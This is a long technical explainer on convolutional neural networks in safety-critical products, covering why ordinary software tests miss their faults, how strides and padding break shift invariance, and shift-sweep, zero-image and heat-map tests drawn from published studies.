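# How convolutional neural networks fail, and how to test them for safety-critical use

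## How convolutional networks work and why ordinary software tests miss their faults

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into an answer, such as the label "stop sign" or a box around a suspicious spot on a lung scan. It slides small grids of numbers over the image and combines the results layer by layer. A training procedure sets those numbers, rather than a programmer. It starts from random values and adjusts them, using a large set of images with known answers, until the network's output mostly agrees with those answers. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, Kunihiko Fukushima stacked layers of local detectors in his Neocognitron of 1980, and Yann LeCun and collaborators trained such a network from end to end on handwritten ZIP codes in 1989. The breakthrough came in 2012 on ImageNet, a very large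 collection of labelled photographs.

CNNs are now used in products whose mistakes can injure people. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) reports wide use of CNNs in cars to detect objects in camera images and to merge camera data with lidar (laser ranging). In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared a Fujifilm product on May 27, 2026 that uses a CNN to detect lung nodules on CT scans and marks them for the reader. In cancer imaging research, 23 of the 34 studies in the systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* used a CNN.

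### Filters and feature maps

The small grid of numbers is a filter, and the numbers are its weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, a set of lecture notes, writes this for a one-dimensional signal x of length W and a filter u of width w as

y_i = u_1·x_i + u_2·x_(i+1) + … + u_w·x_(i+w−1)

which gives W − w + 1 responses, one for each place where the filter fits.

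The filter (−1, 1) computes the next value minus the current value. Suppose it is applied to the signal (0, 0, 3, 3, 0), which could be the brightness along a row of pixels that crosses a bright stripe. The four responses are 0−0, 3−0, 3−3 and 0−3, or (0, 3, 0, −3). The filter detects the edges of the stripe because its response is positive where the brightness rises, negative where it falls and zero where it stays the same.

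A CNN then passes each response through an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result here is (0, 3, 0, 0), which keeps only the response to the rising edge. Without a nonlinear function like this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and the extra layers would add nothing.

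In two dimensions, the filter slides across and down, producing a grid of responses called a feature map. A 3×3-pixel filter on a colour photograph spans all three colour channels, so it has 27 weights. A layer applies many filters, and the next layer's filters slide over the resulting stack of maps.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, which keeps their number small enough to be practical. Fleuret calculates that a layer connecting every value in a 256×256 colour image to every value in an output of the same size needs about 39 billion weights, or some 150 gigabytes. Three 3×3 filters produce an output of nearly that size with only 81 weights. Sharing weights assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in the others.

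### What happens when the object moves

Now shift the stripe one step to the right.

| | Signal | After the filter | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0, −3 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| Shifted | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

The response has moved one step too. This property is called translation equivariance. *Convolutional Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, defines it as f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning that shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting. Invariance is the stronger requirement that the output not change at all, f(g(x)) = f(x). The feature maps above are not invariant, but their largest value is, since it is 3 in both rows.

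Convolution is equivariant to shifts but, as Goodfellow and his co-authors point out, not to rotation or changes of scale, so a network needs another way to handle a tilted sign or a distant pedestrian. In practice, that often means including many tilted and distant examples in the training data.

Max pooling also takes the largest value, replacing each small neighbourhood of a feature map with its maximum. Goodfellow and his co-authors describe the result as approximately invariant to small shifts. Designers usually combine pooling with a stride, keeping only every second or nth position to shrink the map and reduce computation. The stride can weaken this invariance. If only the first and third positions in the table are kept, the response disappears from the original map but remains in the shifted one.

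Feature maps also shrink because a filter has to fit inside its input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 filters, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200 and so lose 30% of it, all from the border. The usual remedy is padding, which surrounds the image or feature map with extra values, normally zeros.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can influence it. A unit in a first layer of 2×2 filters depends on four pixels, and a unit in a second such layer depends on nine. Strides and pooling make the field grow faster. Early layers therefore respond to small edges and patches of colour, and only units deep in the network can depend on a whole car.

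### Classifiers and object detectors

A classifier reduces the last feature maps to one score per class and returns a label for the whole image. An object detector retains position information and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label. Fujifilm's product is a detector that draws a rectangle around each suspected nodule, and the radiologist judges whether the nodule is malignant. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the perception module of an automated car as passing the planning module either a list of detected objects or a segmentation map, which divides the image into regions by class.

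When an object moves within the image, a classifier's label should stay the same (invariance), while a detector's box should move with the object (equivariance). Detectors can also fail in more ways than classifiers. They can miss an object, report one that does not exist, put the box in the wrong place, or place the box correctly but assign the wrong label.

### Why ordinary tests miss the faults

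Very little of how testers check conventional software carries over to a CNN. If a conventional program contains the rule "if the obstacle is nearer than 20 metres, brake", a tester can read the rule, try 19 metres and 21 metres, confirm that each runs the correct branch, and compare the results with the written requirement.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* implements the entire sliding operation in a function of a few lines, with two nested loops and no conditional. Any photograph runs every line, so one test image gives full code coverage without showing whether the network handles a second image correctly. An obvious fix is to count neurons as if they were program statements, but *DeepKnowledge* (2024), a paper on testing deep networks, rejects this as inaccurate.

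The weights determine the network's behaviour, which makes it awkward to test, as a small experiment in the same textbook illustrates. The experiment applies a hand-written edge filter (1, −1) to an image that is white with a black band down the middle. It then trains a layer with two random initial weights, using only the image and the filter's output. After ten rounds of adjustment, one run ends with the weights 1.04 and −0.93. On an evenly white area, the hand-written filter returns exactly 0, while the learned one returns about 0.11.

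A unit test that requires zero would fail, but that wouldn't establish a bug, because a later layer might suppress the 0.11 completely or amplify it, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the filter alone. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) make the general point that the behaviours of interest emerge from the system as a whole, so a tester cannot easily check its parts one at a time. They add that the defect may lie in the training data, the training program or the underlying software library. Repair is also awkward, because an engineer can fix the braking rule by editing a line, whereas the usual fix for a CNN is more training, which can change any weight in the network and puts every earlier test result in doubt.

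Convolutional networks also lack a specification to test against. No document defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Someone pushing a bicycle presumably counts as one, as does a child in a dinosaur costume, but a life-size figure on a bus advertisement does not. Zhang and colleagues observe that many of the properties people want from these systems are hard to state formally. Development teams use labelled examples instead, which leaves them with no stated requirement for cases the examples don't cover.

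This leads to the test oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. For the braking rule it is the requirement document, but for a new photograph it is usually a person who looks at the image and writes down what is there. Zhang and colleagues note that companies commonly buy such labels from outside firms, that the labels can be expensive, and that many tasks require specialist knowledge.

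Fujifilm's clearance file shows how much expert work a careful oracle requires. The test set held 300 chest scans, 100 with at least one nodule and 200 without, and the "truth" for each was the majority verdict of three board-certified thoracic radiologists. Fifteen thoracic radiologists then read the same scans. Their average area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.768 without the software and 0.835 with it. So specialists working alone disagreed with the panel fairly often. If the panel was wrong about a scan, a network that got it right would be scored as wrong.

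Testers without human labels can run several systems built for the same task and investigate where they disagree. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that separate implementations can share the same error, which seems a serious worry for CNNs because their makers often train them on the same public datasets. The paper attributes the lack of a test oracle, a way to determine the correct output, to non-determinism, meaning that learning systems change their answers over time. That explanation does not fit most CNNs in products. Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that a network which learns only during development has fixed weights afterwards and behaves deterministically. It will give the same answer each time it receives the same image, but nobody has established whether that answer is right.

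What developers do instead is measure in bulk. They hold back part of the labelled images, run the trained network on them and report the share it gets right. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity this is meant to estimate as

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

where h(x) is the network's label, c(x) the true one, and D the distribution of future data. Two weaknesses are visible in the formula. The estimate is only as good as the match between the held-back images and D, and D lies in the future, in weather and hospitals that the team may never have sampled. E(h) is also an average. A network that scores 99% on 10,000 images has made 100 mistakes, and the score is the same whether those mistakes are scattered at random or include every cyclist photographed at dusk.

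### Three groups of failure

Finding a failure like the one with cyclists at dusk takes tests aimed at a particular cause. Pavlitska and colleagues sort the limitations of driving networks into five kinds: generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Their list is useful for risk assessment because each limitation leads to a hazard. Sorting faults by where they originate is more useful for choosing tests, and it gives three groups.

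Some failures come from convolution and downsampling themselves. The stride in the worked example is one source and padding is another. These faults depend on where an object is in the frame, and an engineer can often trace them to a particular layer and redesign it.

Other failures can occur in any image network. A network may rely on a cue that predicts the label only in the training data. An attacker may alter pixels or print a sticker. One threat that Pavlitska and colleagues analyse is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network report an empty road. Fog, blur or an unfamiliar scanner can also cause errors. Convolution shapes these failures because early filters respond to small local patterns, and because shared weights let a pattern that activates a filter in one place activate it almost anywhere in the image.

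Researchers separate these two groups by comparing CNNs with vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the picture into patches and uses attention, which computes from the patches' content how much each patch should influence the others. A fault that appears in CNNs but not in similarly trained ViTs is probably due to convolution, while one that appears in both probably has another cause.

The remaining failures arise in the deployed system around the network, which includes the camera, the chip and the vehicle. *Convolutions Predictable Offloading to an Accelerator* (2026) explains that CNNs often have to run on specialised processors to be fast enough, because they need so many multiplications. A flipped bit in such a chip's memory can change a weight, and because of weight sharing the error then recurs at every position where the filter applies. Slow processing is also a hazard. Liotou and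 colleagues warn that detections can be out of date by the time they reach the planning software, and Pavlitska and colleagues warn that a late answer can delay braking. To fit a small chip, engineers also compress networks by storing weights at lower precision or deleting some of them. Pavlitska and colleagues say such optimisations typically reduce accuracy or robustness, so test results from the full-size network may not hold for the compressed one that ships.

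These kinds of fault can overlap. Mud on a lens is a camera problem, but it can lead to a wrong label, which is a network problem. Because the weights are fixed, engineers can narrow down the cause by saving the image that triggered the failure and running it through the original network on a workstation. If the network gives the same wrong answer, the cause is in the image or the weights. If it gives the right answer, the likely causes are the chip, the compression or the timing.

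## Position in the image: one-pixel shifts, downsampling and padding

A convolutional layer responds the same way wherever an object appears, but a whole network's prediction may change when the object moves by one pixel. Two routine design choices, strides and padding, cause this.

### Why a stride breaks invariance

In the worked example, the bright stripe produced the feature map (0, 3, 0, 0), and the same stripe one pixel further right produced (0, 0, 3, 0). A stride of 2 keeps every second value, starting from either the first or the second.

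| | Full map | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Shifted by two pixels | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

An ordinary network uses the same grid for every image. With either grid, the edge of the stripe is kept at some stripe positions and discarded at others, and no later layer can recover a discarded 3.

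Max pooling has the same weakness when it moves in steps of two. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) as an example. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1). After a shift of one position, every pair contains a 1, so the result is (1, 1, 1, 1).

Downsampling leaves a network invariant only to shifts by a multiple of the stride. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so after five layers with a stride of 2, the shift must be a multiple of 32 pixels. Zhang measured this inside VGG, a classic CNN with five pooling layers. Feature maps moved exactly with the input up to the first downsampling step. After that step they did so only for even shifts, and each further step doubled the interval. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018)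 gives a combined downsampling factor of 60 for a larger network, InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift.

### The sampling theorem and shiftability

Signal engineers knew about this problem, called aliasing, long before neural networks. It is the distortion that occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely for the detail it contains. For example, a turning wheel can seem to spin backwards on film because the camera records too few frames per second. Under the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, avoiding aliasing requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. A lone spike like the 3 above contains very high frequencies, so keeping every second value is not enough. A broad hump might survive because its frequencies are mostly lower.

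Azulay and Weiss apply the theorem to CNNs through a property that Simoncelli and colleagues had named "shiftability" in 1992. A response r is shiftable if the values at the kept positions x_i are enough to work out the value at every position x:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) · r(x_i)

Here B is a fixed curve that interpolates between samples. Many CNNs end in global average pooling, which reduces each final feature map to its average. If the map is shiftable, this average does not change when the object moves. The proof takes one line:

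Σ_x r(x) = Σ_i r(x_i) · Σ_x B(x − x_i) = K · Σ_i r(x_i)

The left side sums the response over all positions. Ignoring the borders, moving the object only rearranges the terms, so this sum does not change. Because K is constant, the sum over the kept positions on the right cannot change either. The stripe fails the test, since its kept values add up to 0 before the shift and 3 after it.

The standard remedy is to blur a signal before discarding samples, which removes the high frequencies. This would be enough in a purely linear system, but a CNN applies a ReLU afterwards, and Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show how the ReLU undoes the benefit of blurring.

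| Step | First signal | Shifted signal | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur with (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Subtract 5, then ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |

(Their own table has 6 in place of the final 1, as if the unit passed the whole value once it exceeded 5, but the conclusion is the same.) After sampling, the two signals still describe the same hump and have the same sum, but one peaks at 4 and the other at 6, so a unit with a threshold between those values responds to only one of them. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) argues that neither more blurring nor a perfect low-pass filter helps, because the two sets of samples always differ somewhere and the ReLU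 then treats them differently.

Whether a given network is shiftable therefore depends on its learned weights, and a tester has to measure it.

### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss took six ready-trained networks from two software libraries and showed each of them 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, in pairs that differed by one pixel. They made the pairs in four ways:

- They cut a square from the photograph, then moved the square by one pixel.
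- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

The networks changed their top label in up to 30% of cases, even though people could not see the difference between the two images in a pair. This is a high rate given that the experimenters applied one fixed change to each image and did not search for a harmful one.

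The 30% figure comes from the less natural procedures. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, moving the cut-out square changed 5 to 14% of labels, while moving a small picture on black changed 11 to 29%. The ResNet-50s from the two libraries, which share an architecture but were trained separately, changed their labels for 6% and 14% of the moved squares. A published figure for an architecture is therefore a poor substitute for testing the weights that will be deployed.

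Training normally includes randomly shifted crops of each picture. Azulay and Weiss argue that a network learns invariance from these crops, but only for pictures like those in the training set. ImageNet's pictures have many regularities. Nearly all its Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in close-up with the face in the middle. To test the idea, the researchers scored each image's typicality by how closely its features matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the label was close to zero for the most typical images and approached 30% for the least typical, even though all of these images came from the crop procedure used in training.

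The network is most stable when a dog, a pedestrian or a lesion appears in an ordinary pose at an ordinary distance. Such images make up most of the average test set, so a safety test of shift stability should draw on rare images in particular.

### Consistency and worst-case robustness

Later work uses two measures, which Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, define side by side. Write f(I) for the network's output on image I and T(I, Δ) for the image shifted by Δ. Let 1{…} equal 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Then

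consistency = average over images and random shifts of 1{f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))}

worst-case robustness = average over images of the minimum over all allowed Δ of 1{f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))}

Consistency is the chance that a random shift leaves the output unchanged. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose output no allowed shift can change, and it can never exceed consistency. For a camera on a moving car, consistency roughly measures how much the output flickers from frame to frame. Worst-case robustness is the better guide for a fixed camera above a production line, where the same part may appear at the same bad offset all day. It is also the better guide when someone is trying to cheat. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

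Neither measure depends on whether the labels are correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" scores 100% on both. Michaeli and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly at every allowed shift.

Shifman and Weiss measured several modern networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, chosen so that the object stayed in view. They shifted each image by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph, which removed a column of pixels on one side and added a new column on the other. ConvNeXt is a modern CNN. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection. The alias-free network is a CNN that Michaeli and colleagues redesigned to be immune to shifts. All figures are percentages.

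| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, 1 pixel | Worst case, 1 pixel | Worst case, up to 9 pixels | Worst case for features, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 69.8 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 65.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Alias-free network | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

Robustness to small shifts has improved since 2018, but ResNet-50 still changes its label after about one in 18 random shifts. For 30% of images, at least one shift of up to nine pixels changes the label.

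The last column concerns the features inside the network. The researchers used each image's feature vector to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures of the same class, and checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the match. With DINOv2, it did for almost 38% of images. Developers often buy or download such a network and train only a small final part for their own task, so they can learn little about their product's stability from the stability of the original labels.

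### Blurring, choosing the grid and removing aliasing

The simplest fix is to remove subsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained a CNN without it on CIFAR-10, which has 32×32-pixel images. The network was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate (80%) as a version with subsampling. Removing subsampling takes too much computation to be practical on large images, so other researchers have tried to make downsampling safer.

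Zhang observes that max pooling first takes the maximum at every position, which is harmless, and then discards some positions. Anti-aliasing inserts a small blur between these two steps. In the example above, the two results (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are much closer to each other. On ImageNet the blur raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the filter, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The blur also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is unusual for a robustness measure and makes it easy to recommend. It only partly fixes the problem, for the reason given in the ReLU example. When Azulay and Weiss tested anti-aliased networks with small pictures on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of labels.

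Chaman and Dokmanić leave the aliasing in place and change the grid. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes the result for every possible grid and keeps the one with the most energy (the largest sum of squares). For the original stripe, the candidates are (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the method keeps (3, 0). For the shifted stripe, they are (0, 3) and (0, 0), and it keeps (0, 3). Both results retain the edge and differ only in position, so global pooling gives the same number for both, with or without a ReLU. Networks with this sampling reached 100% consistency, even before training.

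That figure holds for shifts by whole pixels, but a moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and colleagues tested half-pixel shifts on ConvNeXt and found that adaptive sampling raised consistency only from 92.0% to 93.2%. When they searched over a range of fractional shifts, worst-case accuracy was lower with adaptive sampling than without it (76.3% against 77.8%).

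Their alias-free network addresses the aliasing caused by the ReLU. The ReLU's sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate is enough after it. A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d, so the network replaces the ReLU with a quadratic whose coefficients it learns. It upsamples the map before each activation to make room for the new frequencies, then filters and downsamples it afterwards. The researchers prove that the result is invariant to whole and fractional shifts, and they measured 100% consistency for both. Ordinary accuracy fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, but worst-case accuracy over half-pixel shifts rose from 73.7% to 81.0%. The advantage was larger on corrupted images. In networks without the guarantee, the accuracy lost to small shifts rose from 5% on lightly corrupted images to as much as 23% on the worst, which suggests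 that testing shifts only on clean photographs underestimates the loss.

The guarantee requires more computing time. Training took 418 hours instead of 84 on the same kind of machine, and processing one image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. The researchers expect better code to narrow the gap. Until it does, the network may be too slow for a control system with a tight deadline.

Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) address the sampling step in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* by describing each feature map with a set of smooth, wave-like curves centred on the map's largest value. The centre moves with the image, so the description stays the same. They report 100% consistency and better accuracy than the unmodified networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST-rot, which all contain tiny images. It is not yet known how well the method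 works on ordinary-sized photographs.

Replacing the final layers of an older network can make it both smaller and less sensitive to shifts. VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced them with global average pooling and a single small layer, cutting the trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000. The average relative loss under shifts of up to 50 pixels fell from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss rose and fell at regular intervals, which the researchers attribute to the stride of the pooling layers.

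### Guarantees for wrapped images and real camera motion

Most of the guarantees in this field concern cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right reappears on the left. This simplifies the mathematics because no content enters or leaves the picture. When a real camera moves, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters. The alias-free network, though proven to be 100% consistent under cyclic shifts, still changed its label on 2.7% of Shifman and Weiss's images after at least one realistic one-pixel shift. For about 10% of the images, such a shift also changed which other picture had the most similar features.

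Adaptive sampling and the Gaussian-Hermite method are open to the same objection, because both choose a reference from the content of the map, and new content at the edge of the frame could change that choice. To avoid black borders in their test images, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tile copies of each image into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out the middle. For a pure shift, this gives the same picture as wrapping the image round, so they too measured the easier case.

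Michaeli and colleagues accept the limitation and note that no complete guarantee is possible for real motion, because the object may leave the frame. They also name settings in which a cyclic shift is realistic. A retinal photograph has a uniform dark surround, so moving the eye within the frame looks the same as wrapping the image. The image from a 360-degree camera on a vehicle wraps around horizontally.

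Shifman and Weiss offer a guarantee for realistic shifts that needs no retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift the same crop is usually still available, still has the highest score and still produces the same answer. For an n×n image, a k×k crop and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that some shift changes the choice of crop is at most

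1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1 this comes to 9%, so at least 91% of images are safe. The formula need not find the object. Multiplying the crop by fixed random numbers worked about as well as a filter designed to pick out blobs. Applied to DINOv2, the method raised worst-case robustness of the label from 93.5% to about 98.7% for one-pixel shifts and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

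The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts, falling to 42% at nine pixels, and it covers only whole-pixel shifts. It also suits classifiers much better than detectors. A 140-pixel crop contains only 39% of a 224-pixel image, and a system that must report every pedestrian in view also has to find those outside the crop.

Data augmentation, or training on shifted copies, needs no new architecture and is nearly universal. In Azulay and Weiss's CIFAR-10 experiments, it increased invariance mainly for the kind of transformation used in training, the same limit already seen with typical and untypical images. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, are more optimistic. They trained networks to recognise objects at one place on a black canvas and then tested them everywhere else. Most networks that started from random weights failed away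 from the trained position, but networks first trained on ImageNet did much better, so invariance had carried over to new objects.

They also found that networks can lose the ability to recognise objects at any position. Some networks learned to recognise rendered 3D objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at a single position, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 80%. Adapting a general network to pictures from one fixed camera is similar, so a company that does this should repeat its position tests afterwards.

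### Vision transformers have the same weakness

Vision transformers (ViTs) also sample the image coarsely, so comparing them with CNNs needs care. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting the image into patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, is mathematically a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A standard ViT then adds a code for each patch's absolute position, which also breaks shift invariance.

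Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers. Its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% in the worst case over cyclic shifts of up to six pixels. ConvNeXt started with nearly the same accuracy, and its worst-case accuracy was 76.6% in the earlier study, which searched over far more shifts. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed. The plain ViT lost the most accuracy of the models tested under realistic shifts but, surprisingly, did better than the transformers with convolutional parts under sub-pixel shifts.

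Scale narrows the difference but does not remove the fault. DINOv2 is about as stable as ConvNeXt-L in the table above, but OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-caption pairs, changed its label for 15% of images under some one-pixel shift. The fault therefore comes from coarse sampling, which CNNs and transformers both use, so replacing a CNN with a transformer does not fix it.

The alias-free approach also works in networks that use attention. Michaeli and Soudry used a form of attention that computes its weights from sums over the whole image, which don't change when the image shifts, and added filters like those in the alias-free CNN. Worst-case accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.3%, while ordinary accuracy stayed almost the same. Training time rose from 69 hours to 487.

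### How padding reveals position

Padding also breaks invariance, even in a network without striding. In principle a filter has no access to its own location, but zeros at the border provide that information.

One filter and a maximum are enough to distinguish the right end of a zero-padded row from the left. For example, the filter (0, 0, 1) copies the value one place to the right of its centre. If a row of four pixels has a zero added at each end, (0, 0, 0, 3) gives (0, 0, 3, 0), so the largest response is 3. The row (3, 0, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 0, 0) because the 3 would have to be copied to a position before the first output, so the largest response is 0.

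Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, demonstrated this in two dimensions. They placed the same patch in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network with a single 5×5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling to identify the patch's location. The network was right every time, whereas a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

They then measured how far from the border the effect reaches. They put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and gradually widened a black margin around the square. BagNet, a network whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, failed once the margin was large. ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart with a margin of 128 pixels. Every pixel of a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of the border, so position information can reach the whole image. Networks with frozen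 filters learned from ImageNet could tell the corners apart further from the border than networks with random filters, so ordinary training seems to strengthen the effect. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) looks for the filters responsible and estimates that at least 1.5 to 3% of the filters in deep CNNs specialise in detecting the padding.

Position can be a useful cue, since the sky is usually at the top. But a network that associates an object with its usual place may miss it elsewhere. Kayhan and van Gemert propose wider padding, so that every weight of a filter passes over every pixel and no response falls outside the map. Biscione and Bowers tried this on a larger canvas with bigger displacements and found that it helped only slightly, as did anti-aliasing. Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more.

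### Blind spots for small objects

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the clearest case of harm from padding. A traffic-light detector found a small but plainly visible light in one frame of a drive, then missed it completely in the next, after the image had shifted slightly vertically.

To find the cause, they fed the detector an all-zero image. The first feature map was flat, as every map should be for a blank image. The second had a one-pixel rim of different values, where the filters had multiplied padding zeros instead of the values found elsewhere in the map. The rim grew thicker with each layer, and from about the eighth layer it spread inwards as lines across the map. Near the top of the image these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light".

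The researchers then moved a real scene up and down. The detector gave the light a high score when it was above or below the affected band, but a score of 7% when it was inside the band, far below the threshold for reporting an object. A map of scores for a light placed at many positions showed the same band of failure.

Part of the problem is a mismatch between image size and stride. Suppose a row of 224 pixels has one zero at each end, and a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two. The first placement covers the left-hand zero and pixels 1 and 2. The last covers pixels 222, 223 and 224, so the right-hand zero is never used. During training, the filters cover zeros only on the left and top, and they become lopsided. For a network with five such layers, the padding is even only if the width and height are each 32a + 1 for some whole number a, such as 193, 225 or 257, so the standard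 ImageNet size of 224 gives uneven padding.

Retraining five classifiers at 225 pixels made the filters much more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, although the extra pixel carried no information. For the traffic-light detector, the researchers replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the border pixels. The detector could then find lights in the former blind band, and its scores were nearly even across the image, apart from a regular ripple caused by the grid on which it places its candidate boxes.

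Both remedies take little effort. The zero-image test, which diagnoses the problem, requires one input and no labels, and takes minutes to run. It should use the same image size as the final product, because a network with even padding at one resolution may have uneven padding at another.

### Shift sweeps

The basic test is to shift each image one pixel at a time and record the network's answer at every position. Stride effects repeat, so for a total stride of 32 pixels, shifts of 0 to 31 pixels horizontally and vertically cover all 1,024 alignments between the image and the sampling grid. Larger shifts only repeat these alignments, though they may still expose padding effects. The most realistic way to make the shifted images is to crop them from a larger photograph, as long as the object stays in view.

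For an object detector, the correct result is a box that moves with the image. (This is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule that allows testing without labels.) The usual score is average precision (AP), which ranks all reported boxes by confidence and summarises how many are right as the confidence threshold falls. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) defines a measure of instability from it:

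ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst

AP_best is the score with the most favourable shift for each image, and AP_worst is the score with the least favourable. AP ranks the boxes from all images together, so the best shift for one image depends on the shifts of the others, and calculating the exact scores would mean trying every combination. The paper approximates them by starting with no shifts and improving one image at a time. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022) introduces a similar measure for networks that find text in photographs, and reports that shifts of one or two pixels changed the detections significantly.

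Small errors in box position can distort such a test, because AP counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box sufficiently. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, moved the predicted boxes by one pixel without changing the images. Mean AP fell by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A tester who forgets to move the reference boxes with the image, or who rounds their coordinates, could therefore report a serious instability that the detector does not have. Counting missed objects separately helps, since failing to detect a pedestrian is a different hazard from placing a box one pixel off.

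### Heat maps of position

Testing only small shifts can miss a band a hundred pixels away where the network fails to detect objects. Testers can find such a band by placing the same object at points across the whole image and colouring each point by the result. Biscione and Bowers used a 19×19 grid of positions to test classifiers. Their untrained ResNet-50 produced a chequerboard pattern, which researchers generally attribute to strides. A continuous band or a weak border would suggest padding as the cause instead.

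*Zone Evaluation* (2023) divides existing labelled images into zones and measures a detector's precision in each. It tested ten detectors on five datasets and found that precision was very uneven across zones and weaker near the borders. Precision in the outer 96% of the image was lower than the usual figure for the whole image, so a small central area was raising the average. This breakdown is useful for a car because someone stepping off a kerb first appears at the edge of the frame. It does not identify the cause, but photographers put their subjects in the middle, so detectors may have had fewer training examples near the edges.

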